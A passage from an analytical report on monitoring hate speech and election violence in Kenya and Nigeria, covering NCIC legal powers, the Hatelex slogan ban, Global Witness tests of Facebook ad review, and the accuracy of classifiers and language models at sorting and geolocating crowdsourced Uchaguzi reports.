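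The same monitoring was also used for fact-checking. PesaCheck, Code for Africa's fact-checking team, produced 301 fact-checks, which led Facebook to label more than 550,000 posts, about 1,800 for each fact-check. A single human judgement, right or wrong, could therefore affect many posts. But a wrong label does limited damage, because the post stays online and nobody's name goes to the police. Fact-checks also deal with rumours, which a search for hateful words mostly misses.

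Code for Africa also held 11 training sessions for the NCIC and placed analysts in its offices for 16 days. Kabongah reports a "universal perception" among respondents, who were UN staff, partners and beneficiaries, that the project was linked to the peaceful outcome. Such a link is hard to test, as Kenya's earlier peaceful election in 2013 had already shown.

### A dashboard that missed the election

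Another team tried to automate more of the work. *Transformer Based Kenyan Election Misinformation and Hatespeech monitoring* describes a dashboard that combined four models to produce hourly and daily reports on Kenyan election tweets. A model derived from BERT, an early language model from Google, detected hate speech. XLM-T estimated whether tweets about each candidate were positive or negative. A balanced random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees trained on equal numbers of bots and humans, identified automated accounts. A fast linear classifier identified the language.

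The abstract gives no accuracy figure for any of the four. The team ran out of time and money to deploy the dashboard before the vote and published the code instead, so it was never tested in the election. Kenyan users often switch languages mid-sentence, which makes a single language label unreliable and would probably have caused problems. The bot detector would probably also have labelled too many accounts as bots unless someone corrected its scores for the actual share of accounts that are bots.

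### What the NCIC can do to a person

Section 13 of Kenya's *National Cohesion and Integration Act* (2008) makes it an offence to use or publish threatening, abusive or insulting words if the speaker intends to stir up ethnic hatred, or if ethnic hatred is likely to result, "having regard to all the circumstances". A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove intent, which the UN's Rabat test requires. The NCIC's own summary of the law, in *Kenya's National Action Plan Against Hate Speech*, mentions intent but not likelihood. Someone who reposts an insult to condemn it doesn't intend to stir up hatred, but a prosecutor could still argue that the repost was likely to.

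The Act gives the NCIC and the courts several ways to act against a person:

| Action | Ground | What the person faces |
|---|---|---|
| NCIC publishes the name | Words that "may undermine" good ethnic relations | Public exposure, with no conviction needed |
| NCIC issues a summons | An inquiry or complaint | A duty to attend, as if the High Court had sent the summons |
| NCIC issues a compliance notice | A complaint it finds proven after a hearing | Sh200,000, 12 months in prison or both for ignoring it |
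| Court convicts under section 13 | Threatening, abusive or insulting words, plus intent or likelihood | Up to Sh1 million (about $8,000 in 2022), three years or both |
| Court convicts of ethnic contempt (section 62) | Words intended to incite contempt, hatred, hostility, violence or discrimination | Up to Sh1 million, five years or both |

A person wrongly reported has some protection. The NCIC must notify the subject of a written complaint and try conciliation where it thinks that could work. Anyone who knowingly gives it false information commits an offence. A person who complains in good faith is not liable to the accused for damage, but the commission can be required to pay compensation.

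The Act requires the NCIC to publish names on the loose test of "may undermine", and the clause does not mention notice or a hearing. A monitor's flag could therefore damage someone's reputation long before any court examined their words.

### A campaign slogan on the hate list

On 8 April 2022 the NCIC published *Hatelex*, a lexicon of hate terms in English, Swahili, Sheng, Kikuyu and Kalenjin, along with some gestures. One entry was "hatupangwingwi", which the commission translated as "No one can arrange us". It came from "Sipangwingwi", a hit by the musician Exray that then deputy president William Ruto's campaign had adopted. Kenyans.co.ke's *Court Makes Landmark Ruling on Ban of Hatupangwingwi Phrase* (2022) reports that Ruto and Exray released a remix called "Hatupangwingwi" the day the list came out. The NCIC's chair, Samuel Kobia, warned that people who kept using the term would face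 consequences. The Standard's *Storm as NCIC releases list of hate speech words* describes a furious reaction.

The entries, which appear in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v National Cohesion and Integration Commission* (2022), do not describe hate speech. The NCIC said "hatupangwingwi" stressed that some families and communities had long been on the edge of power and no longer wanted to be left out. The entry names the groups targeted, "particularly the Luo, and Kikuyu", but a complaint about who holds power is ordinary election talk. A second phrase, "watajua hawajui" ("they will know that they do not know"), fits the law even less well. Its listed targets were supporters of whichever party was weaker in an area, and section 13 does not protect parties. Umati's monitors would have had no reason to record the slogan, because it neither calls for harm nor has any of the hallmarks they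 looked for.

A program that searches for a listed phrase will flag everyone who uses it, including supporters singing the song, rivals mocking it, reporters covering the ban and lawyers arguing against it. Suppose that 2,000 posts contain the slogan and 20 of those threaten somebody. Listing the slogan would add 2,000 flags, of which only 1% would be correct. A party's supporters repeat its slogan most, so nearly all the wrong flags would have fallen on supporters of one of the two leading candidates, whereas a flawed classifier may spread its errors across both sides.

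A lawyers' group, Chama Cha Mawakili, went to court. Nairobi News' *Lobby group in court to lift ban on Sipangwingwi* (2022) reports that the group wanted a quick order before the NCIC could start criminal proceedings against people who used the two phrases. The group also argued that the timing would help some political camps. On 14 July Justice A.K. Ndung'u quashed both entries because the NCIC had not announced its plan, asked for the public's views or told anyone how to appeal, and reasons given afterwards could not make up for those failures. The judge did not rule on whether the words were hateful, so the NCIC is free to try again with a proper consultation.

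The ban had lasted 97 of the 123 days between the list and the vote. Each side paid its own legal costs, including the group that won. Code for Africa had added the NCIC's terms to its own lexicon, but it is unclear whether the slogan was among them or whether anyone removed it after the ruling.

### Bail, withdrawn cases and missing verdicts

Arrests for hate speech in Kenya are well publicised, but their outcomes are harder to follow. In September 2020 police arrested the MP Oscar Sudi on two counts of hate speech and one of offensive conduct. Prosecutors charged a second MP, Johana Ng'eno, with using abusive language likely to stir up ethnic hatred and with insulting the president at a public gathering. A court required Ng'eno to provide Sh1 million in cash bail, equal to the maximum fine for the offence, or a Sh2 million bond before any trial. In *Use of "hate speech" laws and monitoring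 of politicians on social media platforms*, ARTICLE 19 argued that the NCIC should have investigated first.

Ng'eno's case began with a speech. Evidence is harder to secure when a case begins with a post, because users delete posts, accounts disappear and a screenshot often falls short of what a court requires. People Daily's *How NCIC plans to use social media monitoring to curb hate speech* (2026) gives this as the main reason the commission has struggled to win prosecutions.

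Other cases end because prosecutors drop them. Kenya's human rights commission criticised the public prosecutor for withdrawing some high-profile ones (Nyarangi, 2025, *Rights agency faults ODPP for withdrawing high-profile hate cases*). A case may be withdrawn because the accused did nothing wrong, because the evidence was poor or because the accused had powerful friends. An innocent defendant has by then paid for bail and lawyers but gets no verdict that clears their name, and the group they supposedly attacked gets no ruling either. The number of collapsed cases is therefore a poor measure of how many of the original accusations were false.

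People who passed on rumours faced heavier penalties than people accused of hate speech. Under the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018, publishing false information carried up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to Sh5 million, or both. Police investigated or arrested several bloggers and social media users under these provisions, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan court strikes down law criminalising false information online*. The Court of Appeal has since struck them down as too broad. The judges said the provisions risked "criminalising satire, opinions and journalistic inaccuracies", according to NTV Kenya's *Court quashes sections of cybercrimes law used against bloggers, activists*. The provisions could also apply to people who did not know that what they shared was false, as is the case for most people who pass on a rumour during an election.

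### Twenty advertisements on Facebook

Platforms could also make the opposite mistake and let dangerous speech through. In June 2022 the campaign group Global Witness and the British legal non-profit Foxglove tested whether Facebook would approve advertisements that called for ethnic violence in Kenya. Nation's *How undercover probe caught Facebook napping on Kenya elections* describes how the groups collected real hate messages, some of which had circulated during the violence after the 2007 vote, and prepared ten advertisements in English and ten in Swahili. The texts compared people to animals and called for rape, slaughter and beheading. The groups submitted the advertisements from a new page that looked like a news outlet, did not label them as political, and scheduled them weeks ahead so they could delete them before anyone saw them.

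Advertisements made a good test because Meta reviews them before publication and says it holds them to an "even stricter" standard than ordinary posts. Facebook approved 17 of the 20 at first. It rejected three English ones for bad grammar and profanity, then approved them after the groups corrected the spelling and removed some swear words. In effect, the rejection notices showed the groups how to get the ads approved without removing the call to murder.

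None of the 20 advertisements was rejected for hate speech. A review that caught 14% of such advertisements would miss 20 in a row only about one time in twenty, so the true catch rate was probably lower. This estimate is less certain than one from 20 independent trials, because the advertisements came from one account and resembled each other. The test covered only the review of advertisements, not the systems that scan ordinary posts or respond to user reports, and it could not measure false positives because every advertisement was harmful. The NCIC did complain of apparent false positives, asking why Facebook kept rejecting its peace campaign content, according to Nation's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech*. Ingram's *Facebook, Kenya, and the promotion of ethnic violence* notes that Meta had also turned down about 36,000 advertisements aimed at Kenya because they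 lacked the right authorisation or disclaimer. Meta's checks on paperwork, grammar and swearing evidently worked better than its check for hate speech.

Meta replied that it had dedicated teams of Swahili speakers and "proactive detection technology", and that "both machines and people make mistakes". On 20 July it published a post about its election preparations, saying it had acted on more than 37,000 items for hate speech and 42,000 for violence and incitement in Kenya in the six months to 30 April. WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech* reports that Global Witness then resubmitted two of the advertisements, one in each language, and that Facebook approved both again. Without an estimate of how much hate speech users posted, it is unclear whether the 37,000 items were most of it or a small fraction.

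The groups had run the test twice before, with similar results. In Myanmar, Facebook approved an advertisement that used a slur for people of Indian or Muslim origin and called for their killing. In Ethiopia, it approved advertisements that called for the murder of Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people. Global Witness later criticised Facebook over disinformation advertisements before Brazil's election, and published *Facebook fails to detect death threats against election workers in the US*.

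### The seven-day ultimatum

The groups took their findings to the NCIC, which said its own investigations supported them. On 29 July, eleven days before the vote, it gave Facebook seven days to comply with Kenyan rules or face suspension. Commissioner Danvas Makori accused the company of letting itself become "a vector of hate speech and incitement". Two weeks earlier, the High Court had faulted the commission for acting without notice or a hearing.

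Two ministers rejected suspending Facebook almost at once. The information minister, Joe Mucheru, said that the NCIC "don't have the power to shut anybody down", according to African Business's *Ministers refuse to shut down Facebook despite allegations of hate speech* (2022). A suspension would have cut off Facebook's nearly 14 million users in Kenya in the last days of the campaign, and stopped the fact-checks and peace messages that MAPEMA was spreading there. Global Witness did not want a suspension either. In *Is Facebook Putting Kenya's Democracy At Risk?*, it called the platform an important place for people to hear from their candidates, and asked instead for a ban on all advertisements until Kenyans had accepted a result.

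Facebook had not publicly promised any change by the deadline, according to Global Witness' *Facebook failure to act on hate speech ahead of Kenyan election shocking* (2022). Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, later wrote to the two groups that their pressure had helped the company improve its AI systems to find similar content more easily. Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022) quotes the letter and credits the NCIC's pressure with part of the calm after the vote. But the article also says that nobody outside Meta knows how much hate speech Kenyans saw, so the reduction claimed in its title is a guess.

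### Preparing for 2027

Kenya votes again in August 2027, and the state has been strengthening its side of the system in 2026. The NCIC has issued guidelines on how to monitor social media and preserve posts as evidence that a court will accept. These should help defendants as well as prosecutors, because a properly preserved post includes the context that a screenshot cuts off. As People Daily describes them, the guidelines cover how to prove that someone wrote a post, but not how often monitors misjudge what a post means. *Stakeholders in Kenya Commit to Safeguarding the Country's 2027 General Elections* (Oriko, 2026) reports that at a February meeting the NCIC and the digital policy group CIPESA urged electoral bodies, police, regulators and media to act earlier and together.

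The penalties are growing too. The NCIC, the electoral commission, the Directorate of Criminal Investigations and the Registrar of Political Parties have formed a joint committee on hate speech to direct investigations, arrests and prosecutions. The NCIC will also seek to disqualify candidates who break the law, according to *State agencies form joint team to bar hate-speech candidates from 2027 ballot* (Lusige, 2026). An official of the parties' liaison committee said that more than 15 people could be kept off the ballot. A 2023 bill would go further, imposing a fine of at least Sh10 million, ten times today's maximum, or up to ten years in prison, and barring offenders from public office for at least five years (The Eastleigh Voice, *MPs to consider Sh10 million fine, public office ban*).

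Referrals should require more certainty when the consequences are harsher. Under the cost rule, if disqualification makes a false accusation ten times as bad as a miss instead of four times, the certainty needed for referral rises from 80% to 91%. If officials wrongly bar a candidate, that person can't run until the next election, and their supporters can't vote for them.

On 2 July 2026, however, the High Court struck down a 2025 amendment that had let a state committee block websites and applications, according to ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026). The same month, the NCIC warned that online posts carry the same legal consequences as speeches at rallies.

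Enforcement is still likely to be uneven. The police have a rapid response team for hate speech and online monitoring, but their chief told politicians that offenders hide behind false accounts, use encrypted services or host their accounts abroad, according to The Standard's *Police plan strict surveillance at political rallies amid incitement fears*. The police can most easily find people who post publicly under their own names, whether or not their posts are the most dangerous.

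## Uchaguzi and Uzabe: sorting citizens' reports in Kenya and Nigeria

Ushahidi, the non-profit company that helped start Umati, asks the public to report what they have seen, whereas the monitors of Umati and MAPEMA searched for dangerous posts themselves. Kenyan entrepreneurs and activists built Ushahidi's software during the violence after the 2007 vote so that witnesses could put attacks on a map. The name means "testimony" in Swahili. Uchaguzi ("election") is the version that Ushahidi and its partners run for Kenyan elections. Uzabe is a Nigerian version run by Connected Development (CODE), a non-governmental organisation.

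Most messages that reach these platforms are harmless, and far more arrive than anyone can read. Software could help decide which ones a person should see first.

### From a text message to the public map

In 2022 Kenyans could send a report to Uchaguzi by text message, WhatsApp, Twitter or USSD, a menu service that works on any mobile phone. According to Ushahidi's *Uchaguzi FAQs*, a good report gives the place, describes what the sender can see or hear, and leaves out dangerous speech and the names of tribes. Leaving these out keeps the platform from repeating incitement. But if a speaker tells a crowd to drive out their neighbours, a witness who follows the rule can't say which neighbours, which a responder would need to know.

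The software also collected tweets that carried election hashtags such as #KenyaDecides2022 (Magomere and Hale, 2025, *Scaling Crowdsourced Election Monitoring*), so many senders did not know they were reporting anything.

Volunteers then processed the reports. The World Justice Project's *Uchaguzi* counts 91 volunteers, nine in ten of them university students, who received training and a stipend. According to *Uchaguzi-2022* (Mondini, Kotonya and colleagues, 2024), a volunteer gave each report one of ten topics, such as "Voting Issues" or "Security Issues", wrote a short title, set a location and could add more specific tags. A separate team checked the result and published it on Uchaguzi's website. Ushahidi's partners were to pass urgent reports to people who could respond.

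Angela Oduor Lungati, Ushahidi's executive director, told the data company Dataminr that nothing goes on the map until somebody has reviewed it. But not every published report was confirmed as true. In 2022 Ushahidi deliberately published some reports tagged as misinformation, to show people how much of it was circulating. Readers who missed the tag could believe a false accusation against a named official.

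Uzabe relied more on trained people. CODE (2023) reports that it sent over 20,000 volunteer observers to polling stations for Nigeria's 2023 elections and that its situation room verified 12,889 reports. Other counts of the same deployment differ widely, probably because they cover different things. Magomere and Hale received about 80,000 reports from it, of which volunteers had labelled 1,700, and allAfrica's *From Ballots to Battlefields* mentions 1,158 responses. Much of what CODE published, such as the share of polling stations where officials arrived late, seems to come from checklists that observers filled in. Unlike free text from the public, such answers need no sorting.

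### The reports nobody read

Between 27 June and 29 August 2022, volunteers labelled 14,169 text reports about the Kenyan election. Another 86,000 went unlabelled because there were too few volunteers. By Magomere and Hale's count, volunteers labelled about 6% of the reports in Kenya in 2017, 16% in 2022 and 2% in Nigeria in 2023.

Two thirds of the labelled Kenyan reports were opinions, and only 302 (2.1%) were Security Issues. Volunteers most often tagged these as rumours (117 times), followed by dangerous speech (62), violent attacks (32), and abductions and "mobilisation towards violence" (26 each). Uchaguzi's categories do not follow Benesch's definitions exactly. It briefly describes dangerous speech as "threats of violence", so a false warning that the next village is about to attack would probably go under rumours.

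If security problems were as common in the unread reports as in the read ones, about 1,800 of these problems went unseen. The true number may be much lower, since volunteers may have picked out the urgent messages first. It could also be higher if they fell behind, because reports peaked between election day and the announcement of the results, when the risk of violence is greatest.

### Early classifiers

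In 2013, fellows of a summer programme began building a tool for Ushahidi that would learn from volunteers as they sorted reports (described in Data Science for Social Good's *Smarter crowdsourcing for crisis maps*). The same year, Patrick Meier, who worked on crisis technology at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, tested a classifier on reports from Kenya's 2013 election. It used counts of words and pairs of words in each report and its title. Meier reported in *Automatically Classifying Crowdsourced Election Reports* (2013), a post on the blog iRevolutions, that the classifier was 91% accurate at telling whether a report concerned violence.

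The program's recall on violence was 24.8%, according to Magomere and Hale, so it missed about three out of four reports of violence. Its overall accuracy could still be 91% because such reports were rare. The missed reports were among the 9% of decisions it got wrong, so violence can't have made up more than about 12% of all reports (0.09 / 0.752). A program that never marked anything as violence would therefore have been at least 88% accurate.

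Even that result overstated how well the classifier would do on raw messages. A note added to iRevolutions' *Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring Elections (AIME)* (2013) records an objection from Professor Michael Best that the test used reports people had already structured. The data came from Uchaguzi's public website, so volunteers had removed much of the noise and had probably written the titles too.

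Meier's group tried again during Nigeria's 2015 elections, this time live and on tweets. A later iRevolutions post with the same title describes the test. The system collected over four million tweets by keyword. Local experts had suggested words such as "aggressive", "detonate" and "security", but the team dropped many of them to avoid too many false positives. People tagged 571 tweets as examples, of which 14 concerned violence and 8 concerned rigging, and the system then classified 1.26 million others. It failed completely on rigging. Meier reports 47% accuracy for violence, while Magomere and Hale report 33% recall for violence and give the 47% as precision on voting issues. In either case, 14 examples are too few to train or test a violence detector properly.

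More data helped. In *We Need to Go Deeper*, Muchlinski, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a separate neural network for each of three countries, using thousands of labelled tweets from that country's election. Tweets about electoral violence made up 5 to 6% of the data.

| Election | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 74.3 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| Philippines | 78.7 | 74.0 | 75.9 |
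| Ghana | 82.6 | 72.9 | 77.1 |

These scores were only one to five F1 points higher than those of an older method, the support vector machine, and in Ghana the difference could have been chance. To count the separate events the tweets described, the team grouped similar tweets and checked the groups by hand. In Venezuela the neural network marked 27,282 more tweets as violent than the support vector machine did, but these led to only 15 more events, since many people tweet about the same attack.

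A classifier's recall on messages differs from its recall on events. If fifty people report a riot in a city and the classifier misses forty of their messages, the monitor still learns of the riot. But if only one person texts from a village about men gathering with machetes and the classifier misses that message, the monitor misses the event. Platforms that take text messages exist largely to collect reports of this second kind.

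The network found 47 incidents in Venezuela, while ICEWS, an established database of political events, has 16. But the researchers confirmed incidents mainly through news stories linked in the tweets, so their method can't confirm an attack that no journalist covered. They also had high confidence in the results only for tweets in English.

### When the volunteers are wrong

Every classifier described so far learned from human labels, and the quality of Uchaguzi's labels was long uncertain. An evaluation of an early deployment by the Knight Foundation (2012) advised the organisers to define an "actionable" message before training volunteers. For a study by Mondini and colleagues, a team from Dataminr and Ushahidi, an expert at Ushahidi relabelled 500 of the 2022 reports. The volunteers had chosen the same topic as the expert for 252 of them, or 50.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement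 by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.425. When the expert and the volunteers agreed on the topic, they shared at least one tag 71% of the time.

The 500 reports were not a random sample, because the team included at most 100 opinions to get enough examples of rare topics. Opinions formed about a fifth of the test but two thirds of the full dataset, so agreement across all 14,169 reports could be quite different from 50.4%.

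In about half of the disagreements, the volunteer had recorded an event where the expert saw only an opinion. The writer of one tweet complained that the chair of the electoral commission was "messing with the process" to prepare for the annulment of the result. The volunteer filed the tweet under counting irregularities. The writer had not seen any irregularity, and the expert moved it to opinions. With the volunteer's label, a public map would show a supporter's complaint as an incident caused by a named official.

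The team then tested software on the same task. One model, XLM-RoBERTa, was *fine-tuned*, meaning that an existing model was trained further on labelled examples of the task. The others were large language models, each given 25 labelled examples in the prompt. Because every report gets exactly one topic, the overall score is the percentage of reports for which the model chose the same topic as the expert. Macro F1 gives rare topics as much weight as common ones.

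| Labeller | Matched the expert (%) | Macro F1 | F1 on Security Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 50.4 | 48.6 | not reported |
| XLM-RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 49.4 | 27.9 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8 | 36.2 | not reported |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45.0 | 29.3 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6 | 39.7 | 57.1 |

Llama, which Meta released in 2024, classified 21 more of the 500 reports correctly than the volunteers did, a difference that could be luck. Its average score across topics was lower than theirs, and it never correctly identified a report about polling station administration or staffing. Its F1 of 57.1 on Security Issues matters more, because a missed report there may leave people in danger. If precision and recall were equal on that topic, Llama missed about four in ten security reports, and about four in ten of its security flags were wrong. This estimate is loose because the sampling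 rule implies that only about 30 of the 500 reports carried the volunteers' Security Issues label.

The score of 54.6 measures how well the model matched one expert. Because people agree on only half the labels, that is not strong evidence of how often the model was right. Nobody measured how often a second expert would have matched the first. The score would be fairly good if two experts agreed on 70% of reports, but poor if they agreed on 95%.

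The labels also limit what a model can learn. Training on many examples can average out random mistakes, but it can't remove a habit that the volunteers share, such as filing complaints as events. XLM-RoBERTa was trained on the volunteers' labels and scored within a point of them, which is about what one would expect of a good imitation. Models released since 2024 are much stronger, and they would probably do better if Ushahidi gave them written definitions. In the published prompt for sorting topics, the models got only the topic names, with no explanation of how to tell them apart.

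The score also treats all mistakes alike. At 6:34 on election morning someone tweeted that there were no officials and no voting materials at Hospital Hill Primary. The expert labelled the tweet polling station administration. Three language models labelled it a voting issue, which is wrong but would still send it to someone who deals with the electoral commission. XLM-RoBERTa labelled it a security issue, which could send police to a school whose only problem was a late delivery. For deciding who should act, a better test would group reports by the response they need and weight each error by the harm it could cause.

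### Sorting in two steps

Magomere and Hale instead used two classifiers in sequence. The first filters out opinions, jokes and slogans, and keeps *informative* reports, meaning those that describe something on the ground that somebody could use. The second sorts the remaining reports into political rallies, positive events, security issues, voting issues, and counting and results. They trained both on 14,181 labelled reports from Kenya's 2017 and 2022 elections, about a third of which were informative.

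The classifiers also used the three reports received just before each message, the number of days to or from the vote, the hour, and how positive or negative the wording was. Using earlier reports makes sense because a broken voter-identification kit tends to produce several complaints in a row. These additions raised the F1 of the best sorting model from 72% to 75%. The best model on the first step reached 77.5%.

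These figures are far higher than Llama's 54.6, but the two studies measured different things. Mondini and colleagues compared models with an expert across ten topics, while Magomere and Hale compared them with the volunteers' own labels across five topics, after opinions, the most confusing group, had been removed. Magomere and Hale's 75% therefore shows how well software can reproduce the volunteers' decisions. In a sample of the model's apparent mistakes, they judged that the volunteer, not the model, had been wrong in 26% of cases.

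A security report reaches the right category only if the first classifier keeps it and the second sorts it correctly. The first kept 73% of informative reports in English, and the second found 76% of each type on average. If these rates hold for security reports and the two classifiers' errors are independent, about 55% of security reports reach the right category.

The first step kept only 52% of the informative reports in Swahili, compared with about three quarters of those in English. The overall F1 scores, 0.78 and 0.71, were closer because the model was good at filtering out Swahili opinions. The training data contained 9,573 English reports and only 338 Swahili ones. The Swahili test set was also small, with 87 reports. The published precision and recall imply that about 29 of these were informative and that the model found about 15. With so few, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere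 from a third to two thirds, so the gap between the languages is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

Volunteers in 2022 labelled about one report in seven. If they had picked at random, they would have seen about 14% of the informative reports in either language. A filter that lets them see 52% of the Swahili ones is a large improvement despite its flaws, though it helps English speakers more. At the error rates for English, however, the filter would pass about 36,000 of every 100,000 reports, more than twice as many as the volunteers managed to label, so the software would have to rank the reports, with the likely security cases first. Somebody should also read a small random sample of the rejected reports, with extra ones in Swahili, to find out what the filter is missing.

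### Ghosts, and other false alarms

In 31% of the mistakes that Magomere and Hale examined, the model apparently chose the wrong category because of a particular word. It put reports containing "hurt", "mysteriously" or "ghost" under security issues, and reports containing "win" or "stolen" under counting and results. In an election, "ghost" often has nothing to do with death. CODE's report on Nigeria, for example, uses "ghost voting" for a kind of fraud that voter checks are meant to prevent. The model's label would have sent a message about ghost voters to whoever handles violence instead of to an election official.

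Other mistakes were less clearly the model's fault. Some reports fit two categories, as one about armed men stealing ballot boxes would. Others required local political knowledge or a photograph that the model couldn't see. The "positive events" category overlapped with the others, because a message praising the police for a calm queue, for example, is also about security. Magomere and Hale suggest labelling a report's topic first and judging separately whether the news is good or bad.

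### From one election to the next

A new election usually starts with no labelled reports. To see whether labels from an earlier election help, Magomere and Hale took models trained on Kenyan reports and tested them on 1,051 labelled reports from Nigeria's 2023 elections. They then repeated the test after giving some models 105 Nigerian reports to learn from.

| Training data | F1, all types | Security precision | Security recall |
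|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya only (XLM-R) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Kenya, then 105 Nigerian reports (XLM-R) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 105 Nigerian reports only (XLM-R) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 105 Nigerian reports only (simpler classifier) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The Kenyan training clearly helped XLM-R, the same kind of model that Mondini and colleagues fine-tuned. In the last row, a simple statistical classifier, working on sentence representations from an existing multilingual model, did as well with 105 Nigerian reports as XLM-R did with the whole Kenyan collection. It also had the highest F1 on security, though only slightly. The Nigerian data held just 53 security reports, so differences of a few points there come down to two or three messages. A monitoring group could label a hundred local reports in an afternoon and get most of the benefit.

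None of the models found much more than half of the security reports. That would be acceptable for ranking messages that people will read anyway, but dangerous if people read only the messages a model flagged.

The test was also easier than a real deployment in two ways. First, 97% of the Nigerian reports were in English, so it does not show how well the system handles Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. Second, volunteers in Nigeria had labelled only informative reports, so the test left out the first step, where the Swahili reports were lost. A transferred system would also receive opinions, jokes and slogans about unfamiliar parties, and it is unknown how well it would filter them out.

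### AI in live use since 2024

Ushahidi began working with Dataminr in 2023, through the company's programme for non-profits. Dataminr (2024) describes one model that assigns reports to categories and forms, one that finds locations, and one that handles several languages, including English and Swahili. Lungati told the company that work that had taken a hundred volunteers a couple of days now took "just a couple of hours". Ushahidi has since adapted the models to disaster preparedness and climate work, according to Dataminr (2025).

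Speed matters because a report of a threat can't protect anyone if it is read two days later. Dataminr says that important information used to arrive too late to make a difference, but it built the models itself and gives no accuracy figures. Mondini and colleagues say only that early trials in a live system suggest that sorting by topic and tag can save time, citing Ushahidi's 2024 report on sentiment around protests in Kenya. They had not yet tested the location models in live use, and location errors create further dangers.

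Reports also still need to be verified after they are sorted. Confirming an alleged kidnapping takes a phone call, a second witness or a trusted observer nearby. If sorting takes hours instead of days, verification becomes the slowest step, and there will be pressure to shorten it. Moving volunteers from labelling to checking would be a sensible use of the time saved.

### Do these platforms reduce violence?

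Uchaguzi's organisers present it as a way to prevent violence and save lives, and its stated aim is a free, fair and peaceful election. Its findings reached people who could act on them. According to the World Justice Project, Uchaguzi produced eight bulletins for the public, state agencies and organisations abroad, shared anonymised findings with African Union and American observer missions, and sent reports of inaccessible polling stations to Kenya's council for people with disabilities. The polling station reports are the most concrete of these examples, but they have little to do with violence.

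Norbert Wildermuth, a Roskilde University researcher who followed Ushahidi through Kenya's 2010 referendum and its 2013 and 2017 elections, is more doubtful. In the university's *There is potential in digital testimonies*, Wildermuth says media accounts have probably been too positive about the platform's effect. A peaceful election doesn't prove that the platform helped, just as it didn't for Umati, and Ushahidi has trouble naming the people who used its reports. Wildermuth does allow for a preventive effect, and compares the platform to surveillance cameras in a supermarket. An Uchaguzi partner quoted by civictech.africa likewise said that people held back because others would find out.

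Deterrence of this kind works only on people who know someone is watching. The same partners found that some communities had no access to the web, and that others could open the site but didn't know how to read the map. The labelled reports of 2022 also came overwhelmingly from Nairobi and the surrounding counties, so a militia leader in a remote district would have had little reason to worry about being reported.

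In 2022, Kenya's electoral commission also put the handwritten result forms from over 46,000 polling stations online, so that anyone could add up the votes. *Paper Ballots with Digital Transparency* (2022), from the German research institute GIGA, suggests that this combination of paper and openness may have contributed to the calm. This fits Kenya's history, since suspicion about the count had set off the violence after the 2007 vote.

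The link between a report and a response is clearer in Nigeria. According to allAfrica, the situation room in 2023 received word of violence at a polling unit in a closely fought constituency in Sokoto State and sent security personnel, who brought it under control. The article doesn't explain how anyone confirmed the report first or what would have happened without it. It puts election-related deaths in the build-up to the vote at 109.

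Counting incidents on the map would not show whether the platform reduces violence, because a platform that becomes better known will receive more reports even if violence falls. Researchers could test this more fairly by advertising the reporting number in randomly chosen constituencies and comparing violence there with the rest, using police, hospital and press records instead of the platform's own reports. They would need many constituencies, since serious violence is rare in most of them. Without such a test, the evidence supports at most the claim that a report sometimes brings help to a particular place, if someone reads it in time.

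## Publishing where a reported event happened

The location is often the most useful part of a report of violence, because responders need it to send help. It is also the part that can do the most damage if it is wrong or if the wrong person reads it. Uchaguzi's volunteers added coordinates to 98% of the 14,169 labelled reports from Kenya's 2022 election.

### How a message becomes a pin

A person or a program first picks out the words in a report that name a place, such as "Changamwe Social Hall". The next step, geocoding, is usually a search for that name in a database of places and their coordinates. Somebody then publishes the report as a pin on a map, where anyone who opens the map can see it.

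In 2022 volunteers located the reported events by hand. Following Ushahidi's *Geolocation* guide, they pasted the place name into the map's search box and zoomed in to check the result, or used shared lists of coordinates that included the 2017 polling stations. Volunteers who doubted the coordinates had to add a comment in the place name field. That field is empty in nearly 98% of the labelled reports, so readers of the map could rarely have known which locations were uncertain.

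Under Ushahidi's *Publishing* guide, the publishing team checked the map pin against the address, removed personal information and marked the post as unverified unless it came from a trusted source. Other volunteers looked for confirmation from partners, photographs or similar messages, though Ushahidi's *Verification* guide says some posts are impossible to verify. A report of armed men could therefore appear on the public map with an exact location and the label "unverified".

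Many messages name no place. A volunteer could mark such a post "Impossible to geolocate", but according to Mondini and colleagues, reports without a place received a default point in the centre of Nairobi so that they would still appear on the map. Up to about 11,000 reports could have been at that point, since only 2,818 had both a pin somewhere else and a place name in the text. The researchers excluded the default point when they mapped reports by county. Visitors to the website would presumably have seen a large cluster of reports in the city centre, many of them unrelated to anything that had happened there.

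### How accurate the software was

Mondini and colleagues tested whether language models could take over the reading and the geocoding. They tested the reading on 147 reports in which a volunteer had written down a place that also appeared in the title or text. Llama 3.1 matched the volunteer's wording exactly 49% of the time, GPT-4o 46% and Mixtral 40%. An older tool trained on Wikipedia articles matched it 1.4% of the time, because it recognised Nairobi and Mombasa but hardly any schools or halls. Exact matching is strict, since a model gets no credit if it leaves "polling station" off the end of a school's name. On a measure that gives credit for partial overlap, Llama scored 75 out of 100.

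The geocoding test was much more lenient. The program looked up each place name in OpenStreetMap, a free map, and a pin counted as accurate if it fell within 161 km (100 miles) of the volunteers' coordinates. This is a common threshold in geocoding research, but a circle of that radius covers about 81,000 square kilometres, a seventh of Kenya. Kisumu and Eldoret, which both saw serious violence after the 2007 vote, are less than 100 km apart in a straight line, so a pin in one city for a riot in the other would have counted as accurate.

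On the 147 reports, Llama's pins met this standard 69% of the time. The larger test used 2,681 reports that had coordinates but no written place name, and there the best model reached only 41%. Those scores treat a missing pin and a badly wrong one as the same failure. Separating them gives a different picture:

| Model | No pin (%) | Pin within 161 km (%) | Pin further away (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
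| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8 | 38.2 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 38.2 | 42.4 |
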